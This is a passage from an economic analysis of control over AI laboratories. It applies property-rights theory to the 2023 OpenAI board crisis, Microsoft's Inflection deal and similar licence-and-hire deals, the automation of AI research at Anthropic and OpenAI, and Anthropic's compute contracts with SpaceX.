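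This describes OpenAI before November 2023 quite well. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being very informed. The directors learned enough about Altman from Sutskever's document to overrule him, and they used their formal authority to do it.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that urgency increases subordinates' real authority. After dismissing Altman, the directors had only days to judge whether the staff would leave, and they relied on the executives who wanted him back for that information. The directors gave everyone else only a brief explanation for the dismissal. Nadella testified that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice", and Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

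On this view, the directors might have prevailed if they had shared what they knew. The evidence is mixed. Most employees had never seen Sutskever's document and might have reacted differently if they had. But Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, and both signed the letter. Their complaints about him hadn't changed, but acting on them now put the company at risk. Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he feared for the company. Murati testified that Altman had created "chaos" but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

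### Power from access

In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that power in a firm can come from access as well as ownership. Access is the ability to use or work with a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or a person. It gives an employee the chance to specialise, but no right to decide anything. If she specialises, the firm needs her, and she can bargain by threatening to withhold her skill.

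Rajan and Zingales think access can provide better incentives than ownership. An employee with access gains bargaining power only by specialising, whereas an owner has it either way. Ownership can discourage specialisation, since an owner who adapts a machine to one partner makes it worth less to everyone else. This can be a reason to give the asset to an outsider who makes no investment. OpenAI's non-profit resembled such an outsider, though Hart and Moore's model generally counts against outside ownership.

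OpenAI had given hundreds of people access to its weights, its training methods and each other. The directors could lock them out of the company's systems but could not take back what they had learned. Much of that knowledge was about OpenAI's own models, so it would normally have been less useful elsewhere, but Microsoft had a licence to those models.

The three theories disagree about what went wrong for the board. Hart and Moore's model implies that the ownership structure was unsuitable from the start, because it gave control to people the project could do without rather than to those it needed. Rajan and Zingales's implies that an outside owner could have kept control by regulating access, for example by dividing the research so that no group able to leave together knew everything. Dividing the research would probably have slowed it, and Altman and his managers, not the directors, decided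 who worked on what. Aghion and Tirole's theory attributes the problem to the board's lack of information, but it does not easily explain why two of the best-informed people changed sides. I think Hart and Moore's account best fits the last two days, and Aghion and Tirole's best fits the years before.

### Loyalty, shares or chips

None of the theories explains why so many people signed. One explanation is loyalty. Over the weekend Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. At least some of them had probably decided before Nadella announced any jobs on Sunday night, and Brockman and Pachocki left on the first day, when nobody had publicly offered them jobs. *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* (Vance, Ludlow and Savov) quoted the signatories as saying they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment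 and care for our mission and employees". But loyalty to Altman cannot explain why Sutskever signed, since he had spent months building the case against him.

The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars, but Fortune reported that they had not yet wired the money. If the board had stood firm, the sale would probably have collapsed. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated during the crisis in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* that key employees' stakes were each about to be worth more than 10 million dollars. Fortune also reported a claim that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

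*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls OpenAI's employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders", because OpenAI could not do without them and had also promised them a share of future profits. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders but not from these superstakeholders. Money is unlikely to be the only reason employees signed the letter threatening to leave. Almost all of them signed, presumably including recent hires with little money at stake. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman despite holding a stake that he valued at about 5 billion dollars two years later.

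Microsoft's chips may have done less to attract OpenAI's staff than to make their threat to leave believable to the directors. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was also recruiting them. But the staff said they would go to Microsoft, which could offer hundreds of people the hardware they already used and a licence to the models they had built. Microsoft's 25 billion dollar estimate comes to about 32 million dollars per employee, so those who moved might not have lost much money.

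Microsoft's contract reserved computing capacity for OpenAI, so if the staff had left, OpenAI could still have claimed the same chips that they wanted. It would have had little use for the chips and might not have been able to pay for them, but this conflict never had to be resolved. The CMA found that Microsoft could use compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI, but its account of those five days does not mention a threat to cut off supply.

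The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people wanted to work at Microsoft. Signing carried little risk once Microsoft had promised everyone a job, and not signing became riskier as others signed, because those who stayed might have been left in an empty company. SemiAnalysis described a mass exodus as already under way, but hundreds of the technical staff it expected to move never did. Loyalty and money both help to explain why the staff wanted Altman back, but the evidence is not enough to show exactly how much each mattered. Without Microsoft's offer, though, the directors could have waited to see how many people actually resigned.

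### Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024

Microsoft did not have to carry out its plan for OpenAI, but it soon did something similar with Inflection. Siegler, who writes about the technology industry, argues that the deal grew out of that weekend's preparations. The timing fits this account but does not prove it.

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. Its chatbot, Pi, was designed for friendly conversation and had few users. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and other Inflection employees. Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) found that Microsoft had hired almost the whole Inflection team.

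Microsoft also signed several agreements with Inflection. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It extended Inflection's credit and lent back some of the people it had hired, to keep Inflection running during a transition. The CMA removed the amounts from its published decision. Digitpatrox's *CMA clears Microsoft of anti-competitive behavior with Inflection AI ‘arrangements’* puts the reported value of the arrangements at about 650 million dollars. Bloomberg reported at the time that about 620 million of this was for the licence and 30 million for the waiver.

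Microsoft paid Inflection's owners even though the staff were free to leave. It told the CMA that it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. What researchers know overlaps with what their old company owns, such as code and confidential methods, and the owner can sue over that part. Inflection's shareholders could not make anyone stay, but the threat of a lawsuit could make leaving expensive, and Microsoft made no job offers until the shareholders had signed the waiver.

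Inflection kept its models, its intellectual property and Pi. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it turned to selling AI to businesses, and in August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to save computing capacity. It had to borrow back former staff, which suggests that the assets its owners kept were of limited use without them.

### When hiring a team counts as a merger

UK law defines a merger as two "enterprises" ceasing to be distinct, and an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Buying equipment or hiring people on the open market is not a merger. Microsoft argued that it had acquired no enterprise because the employees had resigned individually, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone.

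The CMA disagreed, reasoning that AI technology becomes obsolete quickly, so a laboratory's existing intellectual property is unlikely to stay competitive unless a team keeps developing it. The team is therefore the core of the business, and acquiring its shared know-how could count as a merger even without other assets. Microsoft had obtained a team that carried on Inflection's work on consumer AI. The team already had established projects and ways of working, which Microsoft could not have obtained by hiring people who had never worked together.

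The CMA also had to show that the companies' combined share of some product in the UK was at least 25 per cent. Using visits to chatbot websites, it calculated a share of 60 to 70 per cent, of which Pi accounted for less than 5 percentage points. The total included ChatGPT because Microsoft accepted that it had material influence, which is weaker than control, over OpenAI. Without ChatGPT, the deal would probably have fallen outside the CMA's powers.

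On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal because Pi was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. It therefore never had to say how it would have undone a harmful merger of this kind. A regulator cannot order researchers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

### Later licence-and-hire deals

Other companies have since made the same kind of deal, in which a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires some of its staff without buying the company. The figures below come from press reports.

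| Date | Buyer and company | Who moved | Reported sum | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | Almost all staff | 650 million dollars | The company, its models and Pi |
| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI | The founders and part of the research team | 2.7 billion dollars | Most staff and the chatbot service |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | 2.4 billion dollars | Most staff and the coding tool |
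| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | The founder and other senior staff | 20 billion dollars | The company and its cloud service |
| January 2026 | Google, Hume AI | The chief executive and about seven engineers | Not disclosed | The company and its voice models |

Groq designs chips for running AI models, and Hume AI makes software that responds to emotion in a speaker's voice.

In most of these deals the buyer chose a small part of the staff and left the owner with everyone else. Much of a company's value could leave this way. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to pay about 3 billion dollars for all of Windsurf, and Google paid about four fifths of that for a licence and a few dozen people. Another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left within days. The employees Google had not chosen had no comparable bargaining power until Cognition's offer, because the remaining business did not depend on any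 of them as Google's purchase depended on the founders.

The deals also differ from OpenAI's crisis in how the owners came to agree. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could pay investors for a licence and, if necessary, for a promise not to sue. OpenAI's non-profit had no shareholders for Microsoft to compensate, and its directors objected to Altman himself, so the staff could get what they wanted only if the directors, who held the right to decide, were replaced.

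## Automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI: know-how moves into the weights

OpenAI's staff could threaten its directors in November 2023 because the skill that improved the models would have left with the staff. If a laboratory trains models that can do the same research, much of that skill is in the weights, and the owner of the weights keeps it when people resign. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Hart and Moore's theory to work out how such a change affects who should own which assets.

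### Knowledge that can move

Their model has a headquarters, two local managers and two assets, such as two cafés. The order of events is the same as for the laboratory and the cloud company. The managers cannot do business with each other without headquarters.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never collect most of what people know about their own time and place. In the model, this means that a café is worth nothing without its manager. If headquarters owns both cafés and one manager leaves, headquarters cannot use her café, so owning it gives headquarters no extra reason to invest. A manager has more reason to invest if she owns her café, so the managers should own the cafés as long as nobody can transfer their knowledge.

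Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it together with the café. Whether it should depends on two numbers, λ and α. λ measures the gain from coordination, with an investment worth λ times as much when both cafés run together as it is with one. α is the return a manager can earn on her investment without headquarters, as a fraction of what it would earn if she ran the same café with headquarters.

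Suppose one more unit of a manager's investment adds 1 when she and headquarters run only her café, and λ when both cafés run together. The Shapley value gives her a third of what the unit adds when all three take part, a sixth of what it adds when only she and headquarters do, and half of what it adds when she is alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets λ/3 + λ/6. If she owns her café, she gets λ/3 + 1/6 + α/2, where α is what the unit adds when she is alone. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has stronger incentives as owner, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds.

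| Gain from coordination (λ) | What a manager can achieve alone (α) | 1 + 3α | Manager's return if headquarters owns | Manager's return if she owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The condition holds when α is 0.1 and fails when it is 0.3. It is sufficient but not necessary. When α is 0.3, the managers would invest less under central ownership but headquarters would invest more, and the total could still be higher if headquarters' investment matters enough.

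Headquarters must also be able to use what it learns. If it can handle information from only K of N similar cafés, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés, λ at 1.5 and α at 0.1, the condition holds only if headquarters can handle information from at least eight. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can now take in hundreds or thousands of pages at once.

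### From cafés to laboratories

The chapter concerns firms that use AI, such as café chains and retailers, so applying it to the laboratories that make AI is an inference. However, Hitzig, one of its two authors, was close to the subject, and listed OpenAI as an affiliation beside Harvard on the slides for a September 2025 workshop where Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented the work.

In a laboratory, the researchers take the place of the managers. They know which experiments are worth running and why a training run is failing, and they need chips and weights to use that knowledge. By the chapter's reasoning, they should have owned both as long as nobody could transfer what they knew. They mostly did not, probably because a cluster of chips costs far more than a group of researchers could pay. The argument for staff ownership weakens as models learn to do research.

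Know-how stored in weights passes to everyone who holds a copy, unlike a café manager's knowledge, which passes to one headquarters. In 2023 Microsoft would have had to hire OpenAI's researchers to obtain their skills. If OpenAI now delivers a model that can do part of their work, Microsoft's licence lets it use the model for that part without hiring anyone.

### Owner, staff and compute supplier

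Suppose a laboratory's owner, its research staff and its compute supplier can together produce 100, but any two of them alone can produce nothing. Under the Shapley value each gets 33.3, because only the last to join adds anything and each is equally likely to be last. If the model then learns to do everything the staff did, the owner and the compute supplier can produce the 100 without them, so those two get 50 each and the staff get nothing.

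The compute supplier gets half of what the staff lose, even if it did nothing to automate their work. This holds only if the supplier is indispensable. If the owner could choose among many suppliers, the owner and the staff would have split the 100 equally before automation, and the owner would get almost all of it afterwards. Automating research therefore makes control of scarce chips more important.

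The staff's share falls only to the extent that the owner and the supplier can produce value without them. If those two could produce 40 without the staff, the staff would get 20 and the others 40 each. The value they could produce without the staff can be very different from the share of tasks that the model performs. If the model did nine tenths of the work but stopped whenever nobody directed it, the staff would still get their full third.

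Researchers who foresee this have a reason to keep what they know to themselves, so the owner may have to pay them to pass it on. Suppose automation raises the total from 100 to 120. The owner and the supplier then get 60 each, 26.7 more than before, while the staff lose 33.3. The owner could compensate the staff fully only if the supplier contributed or the total rose to at least 133.3. Giving researchers shares in the laboratory is a partial solution, because the shares gain value when the owner's position improves, whoever does the research.

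### How much research the models do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own research. On 17 September 2026 it released a prototype index measuring how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

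Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged in its post that its own models made the ratings.

There is some reason to be cautious about such self-assessments. In May METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that a survey of staff gave little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

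The 26 per cent cannot replace the 40 in the example above, because a person still supervises all of that work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic's study of its workforce, which found that its AI agents worked more hours than its people for the first time in March 2026. But the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. On this evidence, the staff as a group remain nearly indispensable, though the laboratory may need fewer of them.

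OpenAI has made a similar claim. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

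Both companies have commercial reasons to pursue this. In the interpretation of the AI newsletter thezvi, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, on the grounds that its rivals would otherwise beat it. Recursive self-improvement means an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached this and does not consider it inevitable.

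### Whether research has become faster

A model could do much of a laboratory's work without speeding up its progress, for example if the laboratory was short of chips. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible.

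The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

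METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this acceleration by expanding its training compute more quickly. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would have been roughly 1.2 times as fast as before.

Some of METR's results point to a smaller change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow,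 which would make the speedup look larger.

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR drew this figure from informal polls and interviews, a kind of evidence it had criticised in May. If the employees were right, progress should arguably have been much more than twice as fast, unless something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments or the time senior people have to judge results, was holding it back. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. But thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this.

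METR also found that people still controlled the research and mostly used the models as assistants, although it saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

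### What a takeoff clause would have had to measure

These figures suggest how a contract providing for a takeoff would have worked. Suppose a compute supplier had agreed in 2025 to reserve extra chips for Anthropic once AI had doubled the speed of its research. In August 2026 Anthropic would have been below the threshold according to its public statement and very close to it according to its private report. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. By November METR's best estimate was about 2, but its plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3. Throughout those months, either company could have found support for its position on whether the threshold had been met.

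The supplier would also have struggled to obtain the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A cloud company that develops its own models would be one of those developers. Unless it had already negotiated a right to inspect the evidence, Anthropic, as owner, would decide what it saw.

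A partner might not even know which models produced the recent gains. METR attributed them to unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September or October 2026.

### Which staff remain indispensable

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why AI might not centralise control. One is that models do worse in rare situations with little data, and people often learn better from a few examples. Frontier research consists largely of such situations, so this is probably the researchers' best protection. They expect this protection to weaken as models improve. They also describe how AI picks up unwritten skills from records of experts at work, and senior researchers produce many such records by instructing agents all day.

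They also accept that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, when people have to react quickly to what they see. A takeoff would be such a period. Researchers who noticed a model behaving oddly might need to act before anyone at headquarters understood the problem. This is an argument for giving researchers authority, but a laboratory could do that without giving them ownership.

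The law could also keep people in charge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention merger control, professional licensing and liability rules for AI that nobody has written yet. A law requiring people to approve each stage of a model's development would, if enforced, make some staff indispensable however capable the models became.

Communication delays, another of their reasons, matter little for agents working in a few data centres. The number of agents may matter more. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, nearly six for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those transcripts. Much of the owner's actual control therefore depends on the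 monitoring software and the staff who understand it.

Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the chapter, that AI may move power in the opposite direction. AI could give the person who runs a single restaurant the knowledge of marketing and supply chains that the franchise's headquarters has built up. In the model this would raise α. A researcher who leaves a laboratory might similarly use a good AI model to replace her former colleagues. Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to capable AI, through competing developers or open models. Laboratories that reserve their best models for their own research limit that access, and a departing researcher would still need chips.

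A few senior researchers may also gain from automation while most of their colleagues lose. Business Today reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Suppose 500 researchers were collectively indispensable and shared a third of the 100 equally, and 20 of them can now direct models that do everyone else's work. If those 20 are still indispensable as a group, each gets 25 times as much as before. They would get even more if each were individually irreplaceable. With only two such researchers, there would be four indispensable parties with 25 each, so the two researchers together would get half of the total.

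On the other hand, a small group is easier for a rival to hire and for an owner to pay. The owner can also do more with the people who stay. The Decoder describes a scenario in Anthropic's June report in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. At that ratio, the 23 OpenAI employees who did not sign the November 2023 letter could have done the work of 2,300, if they had the right skills. The directors would then have had much less reason to give in.

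## SpaceX and Anthropic: rented compute and the right to take it back

As models take over more of a laboratory's research, the laboratory depends less on its staff and more on its chips. Anthropic rents many of its chips from SpaceX, whose AI laboratory, xAI, competes with Anthropic. After an initial period, either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

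### How the terms changed during 2026

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The price and exit terms became public on 20 May, when SpaceX filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. In the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total over the three years at nearly $45 billion.

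Musk described the deal differently on 28 May, calling it a 180-day lease with a mutual notice period of 90 days. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point", and that the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). The May prospectus had not mentioned a minimum period, but SpaceX's amended filing in June, the *S-1/A*, allows notice only after an initial three months. Adding the 90 days' notice gives about 180 days, which matches Musk's description. The amended filing also puts the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs in two data centres and confirms that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data.

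The terms had changed again by 26 October, when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, quotes the new terms. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion under two agreements that run into 2029. The payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company could cancel during the initial periods, which end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either could cancel on 90 days' written notice.

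| Document | Monthly fee at full capacity | Most that Anthropic could pay | When either side may first give notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | At any time |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic's confidential draft, reported in September | Not reported | $84.5 billion | Not reported |
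| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion | January and March 2027 |

The $120.5 billion is a maximum. Anthropic's prospectus gives dates only by month, so the first agreement could end between the beginning of April and the beginning of May 2027, and the second between the end of May and the end of June. If both ended as early as possible, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion for the seven months from December 2026 to June 2027.

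Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported on 17 November that Anthropic had kept these terms in its amended prospectus of 10 November and that no cancellation notice was known. Neither company could have used the 90-day clause before January in any case. On 11 November, however, a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, according to which the contract would end by mid-2027. The agreements could first end at about that time. Neither company confirmed the summary. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

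A week later, at a conference in New York, Musk claimed that Anthropic had told him its "highest probability outcome" was to want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reported. SpaceX's total computing capacity at the end of September was 1.7 gigawatts. Anthropic has not announced any such agreement, and Musk was speaking as the seller.

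### The right to leave and the claimed right to judge

Musk said in May that he had met senior people at Anthropic and that none of them had set off his "evil detector". He claimed that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) called this an alleged "Humanity Clause".

No published document confirms that the clause exists. Where SpaceX's amended prospectus describes the agreements, it covers the price, the term, the notice period and the ownership of the models, but not harm. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's prospectus do not mention harm either. The contracts are not public. When staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, asked SpaceX at the end of May whether it had considered filing them, SpaceX replied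 that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. It explained that it could easily find other customers for the chips during a shortage, or use them for its own models, and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

The unpublished text may still contain something close to what Musk described. Compute providers commonly forbid unlawful uses and reserve the right to suspend customers who break the rules. But a ban on unlawful use is much narrower than a right to decide whether a model harms humanity.

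In property-rights theory, the right to end the contract on 90 days' notice is a specific control right, because the contract spells it out. SpaceX can use it without giving a reason. When the notice period ends, the contract no longer limits what SpaceX does with the chips, so SpaceX can train its own model, Grok, on them or rent them to someone else. The right to make those decisions is a residual control right, and the exit clause determines how soon SpaceX gets it back.

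A right to reclaim the chips because of harm would also be a specific right if the agreements contained it. If they don't, SpaceX could claim it only as a residual right, on the grounds that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, and the claim would depend on whether the contract has such a gap. If SpaceX promised the capacity unconditionally until 90 days after notice, it gave up the right to exclude Anthropic for that long, whatever Claude does. SpaceX would have a better case if the parties had left open what happens when a customer's model is causing serious damage. Even without the right to, SpaceX could shut Anthropic out of the machines, which would be control in fact.

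Since SpaceX can give notice without a reason, a harm clause would only let it act immediately instead of after 90 days, and act during the months when neither side may cancel. There is a reasonable argument for such a power, because 90 days is a long time to keep supplying chips to a model that is doing serious harm. But the decision would fall to Musk, whom SpaceX expected to hold about 82 per cent of its votes after its stock market listing. He is not neutral, since he also runs a competing laboratory and in February 2026 called Claude "misanthropic and evil". Harm to humanity is at least as hard for a court to verify as artificial general intelligence, and an interested party would judge whether it had occurred, as in OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft.

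Musk has since softened his position. In July he wrote on X that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that he would never cut off its compute "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. He pointed to his companies' record of dealing fairly with competitors, such as by launching their satellites. The post probably does not bind SpaceX, and it lets Musk decide what counts as hurting Anthropic badly. It carries weight because breaking the promise would damage his reputation, which SpaceX needs if it wants other laboratories to rent from it.

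### Why SpaceX depends on Anthropic

SpaceX told the SEC in June that it did not depend substantially on Anthropic, but Anthropic's rent has since become a large part of its income. One unnamed customer, "Customer B", provided 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5 per cent in the third, or about $5.0 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic, which SpaceX has not confirmed.

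SpaceX's other large tenant is Google. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, provided that SpaceX delivered 110,000 GPUs by the end of September. Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, though Musk claims that it wants more capacity (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If SpaceX's other revenue stays at its third-quarter level, Anthropic will provide about 43 per cent of its total revenue at the full rate, and the two tenants together about 56 per cent. Similarly, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that the two now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

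If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant or leave chips idle. The chips would lose value in the meantime, and SpaceX has borrowed money to buy GPUs. Google's price suggests that SpaceX could find a tenant. It is about $8,400 a month for each GPU, more than twice the $3,800 that Anthropic agreed to pay in May, although Google may be getting newer chips. But few customers can use 300 megawatts at once, and a fall in demand for AI would probably lead Google and Anthropic to give notice at the same time.

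The financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated in the second quarter that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, technical changes and slower service. In the worked model, if the move cost $4 billion and SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else immediately, an equal split of the savings from staying together would let SpaceX demand an extra $2 billion for not ending the agreements. If the chips would instead stand idle for two months, SpaceX would lose $2.5 billion in rent at the May price, and the most it could expect is $0.75 billion. The rent has since risen to about two and a half times the May figure, so both losses are probably larger now.

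The exit clause also affects the price. Anthropic and SpaceX appear to have agreed a fee for about three years, but after the initial periods either side can reopen it every 90 days. Anthropic can threaten to leave if chips become cheap, and SpaceX can do the same if a takeoff makes them scarce, so the deal might, as Musk remarked, be renewed at a higher or a lower price.

In a takeoff, SpaceX might gain more by raising the rent than by taking the chips back. Musk wrote in July that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI". If he is right, a chip running Anthropic's models is probably worth more than the same chip running Grok, and SpaceX couldn't run Anthropic's models itself because it has no copy of the weights. Musk already treats lost rent as a cost of using chips internally. Udinmwen reports that he told engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, because Anthropic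 and Google pay billions for that capacity. He would have more reason to take the chips back if xAI caught up, or if he wanted to slow Anthropic down and was willing to lose the rent.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to a Data Center Dynamics report relayed by Infobae. Anthropic must pay even if it does not use all the capacity. In the table, the sums for Google, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda come from the draft prospectus, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amazon's comes from the October filing, as reported in Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars*.

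| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Reported exit terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | $111 billion | Mostly non-cancellable |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Mostly non-cancellable |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Mostly non-cancellable |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Partly conditional on their financing and premises |

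A non-cancellable contract with Google gives Anthropic much stronger specific rights in a takeoff. Google could not end the contract just because the chips had become more valuable, though it would still decide anything the contract left open, such as who gets unreserved capacity. In exchange, Anthropic would have to keep paying Google in a slump, whereas it could stop paying SpaceX.

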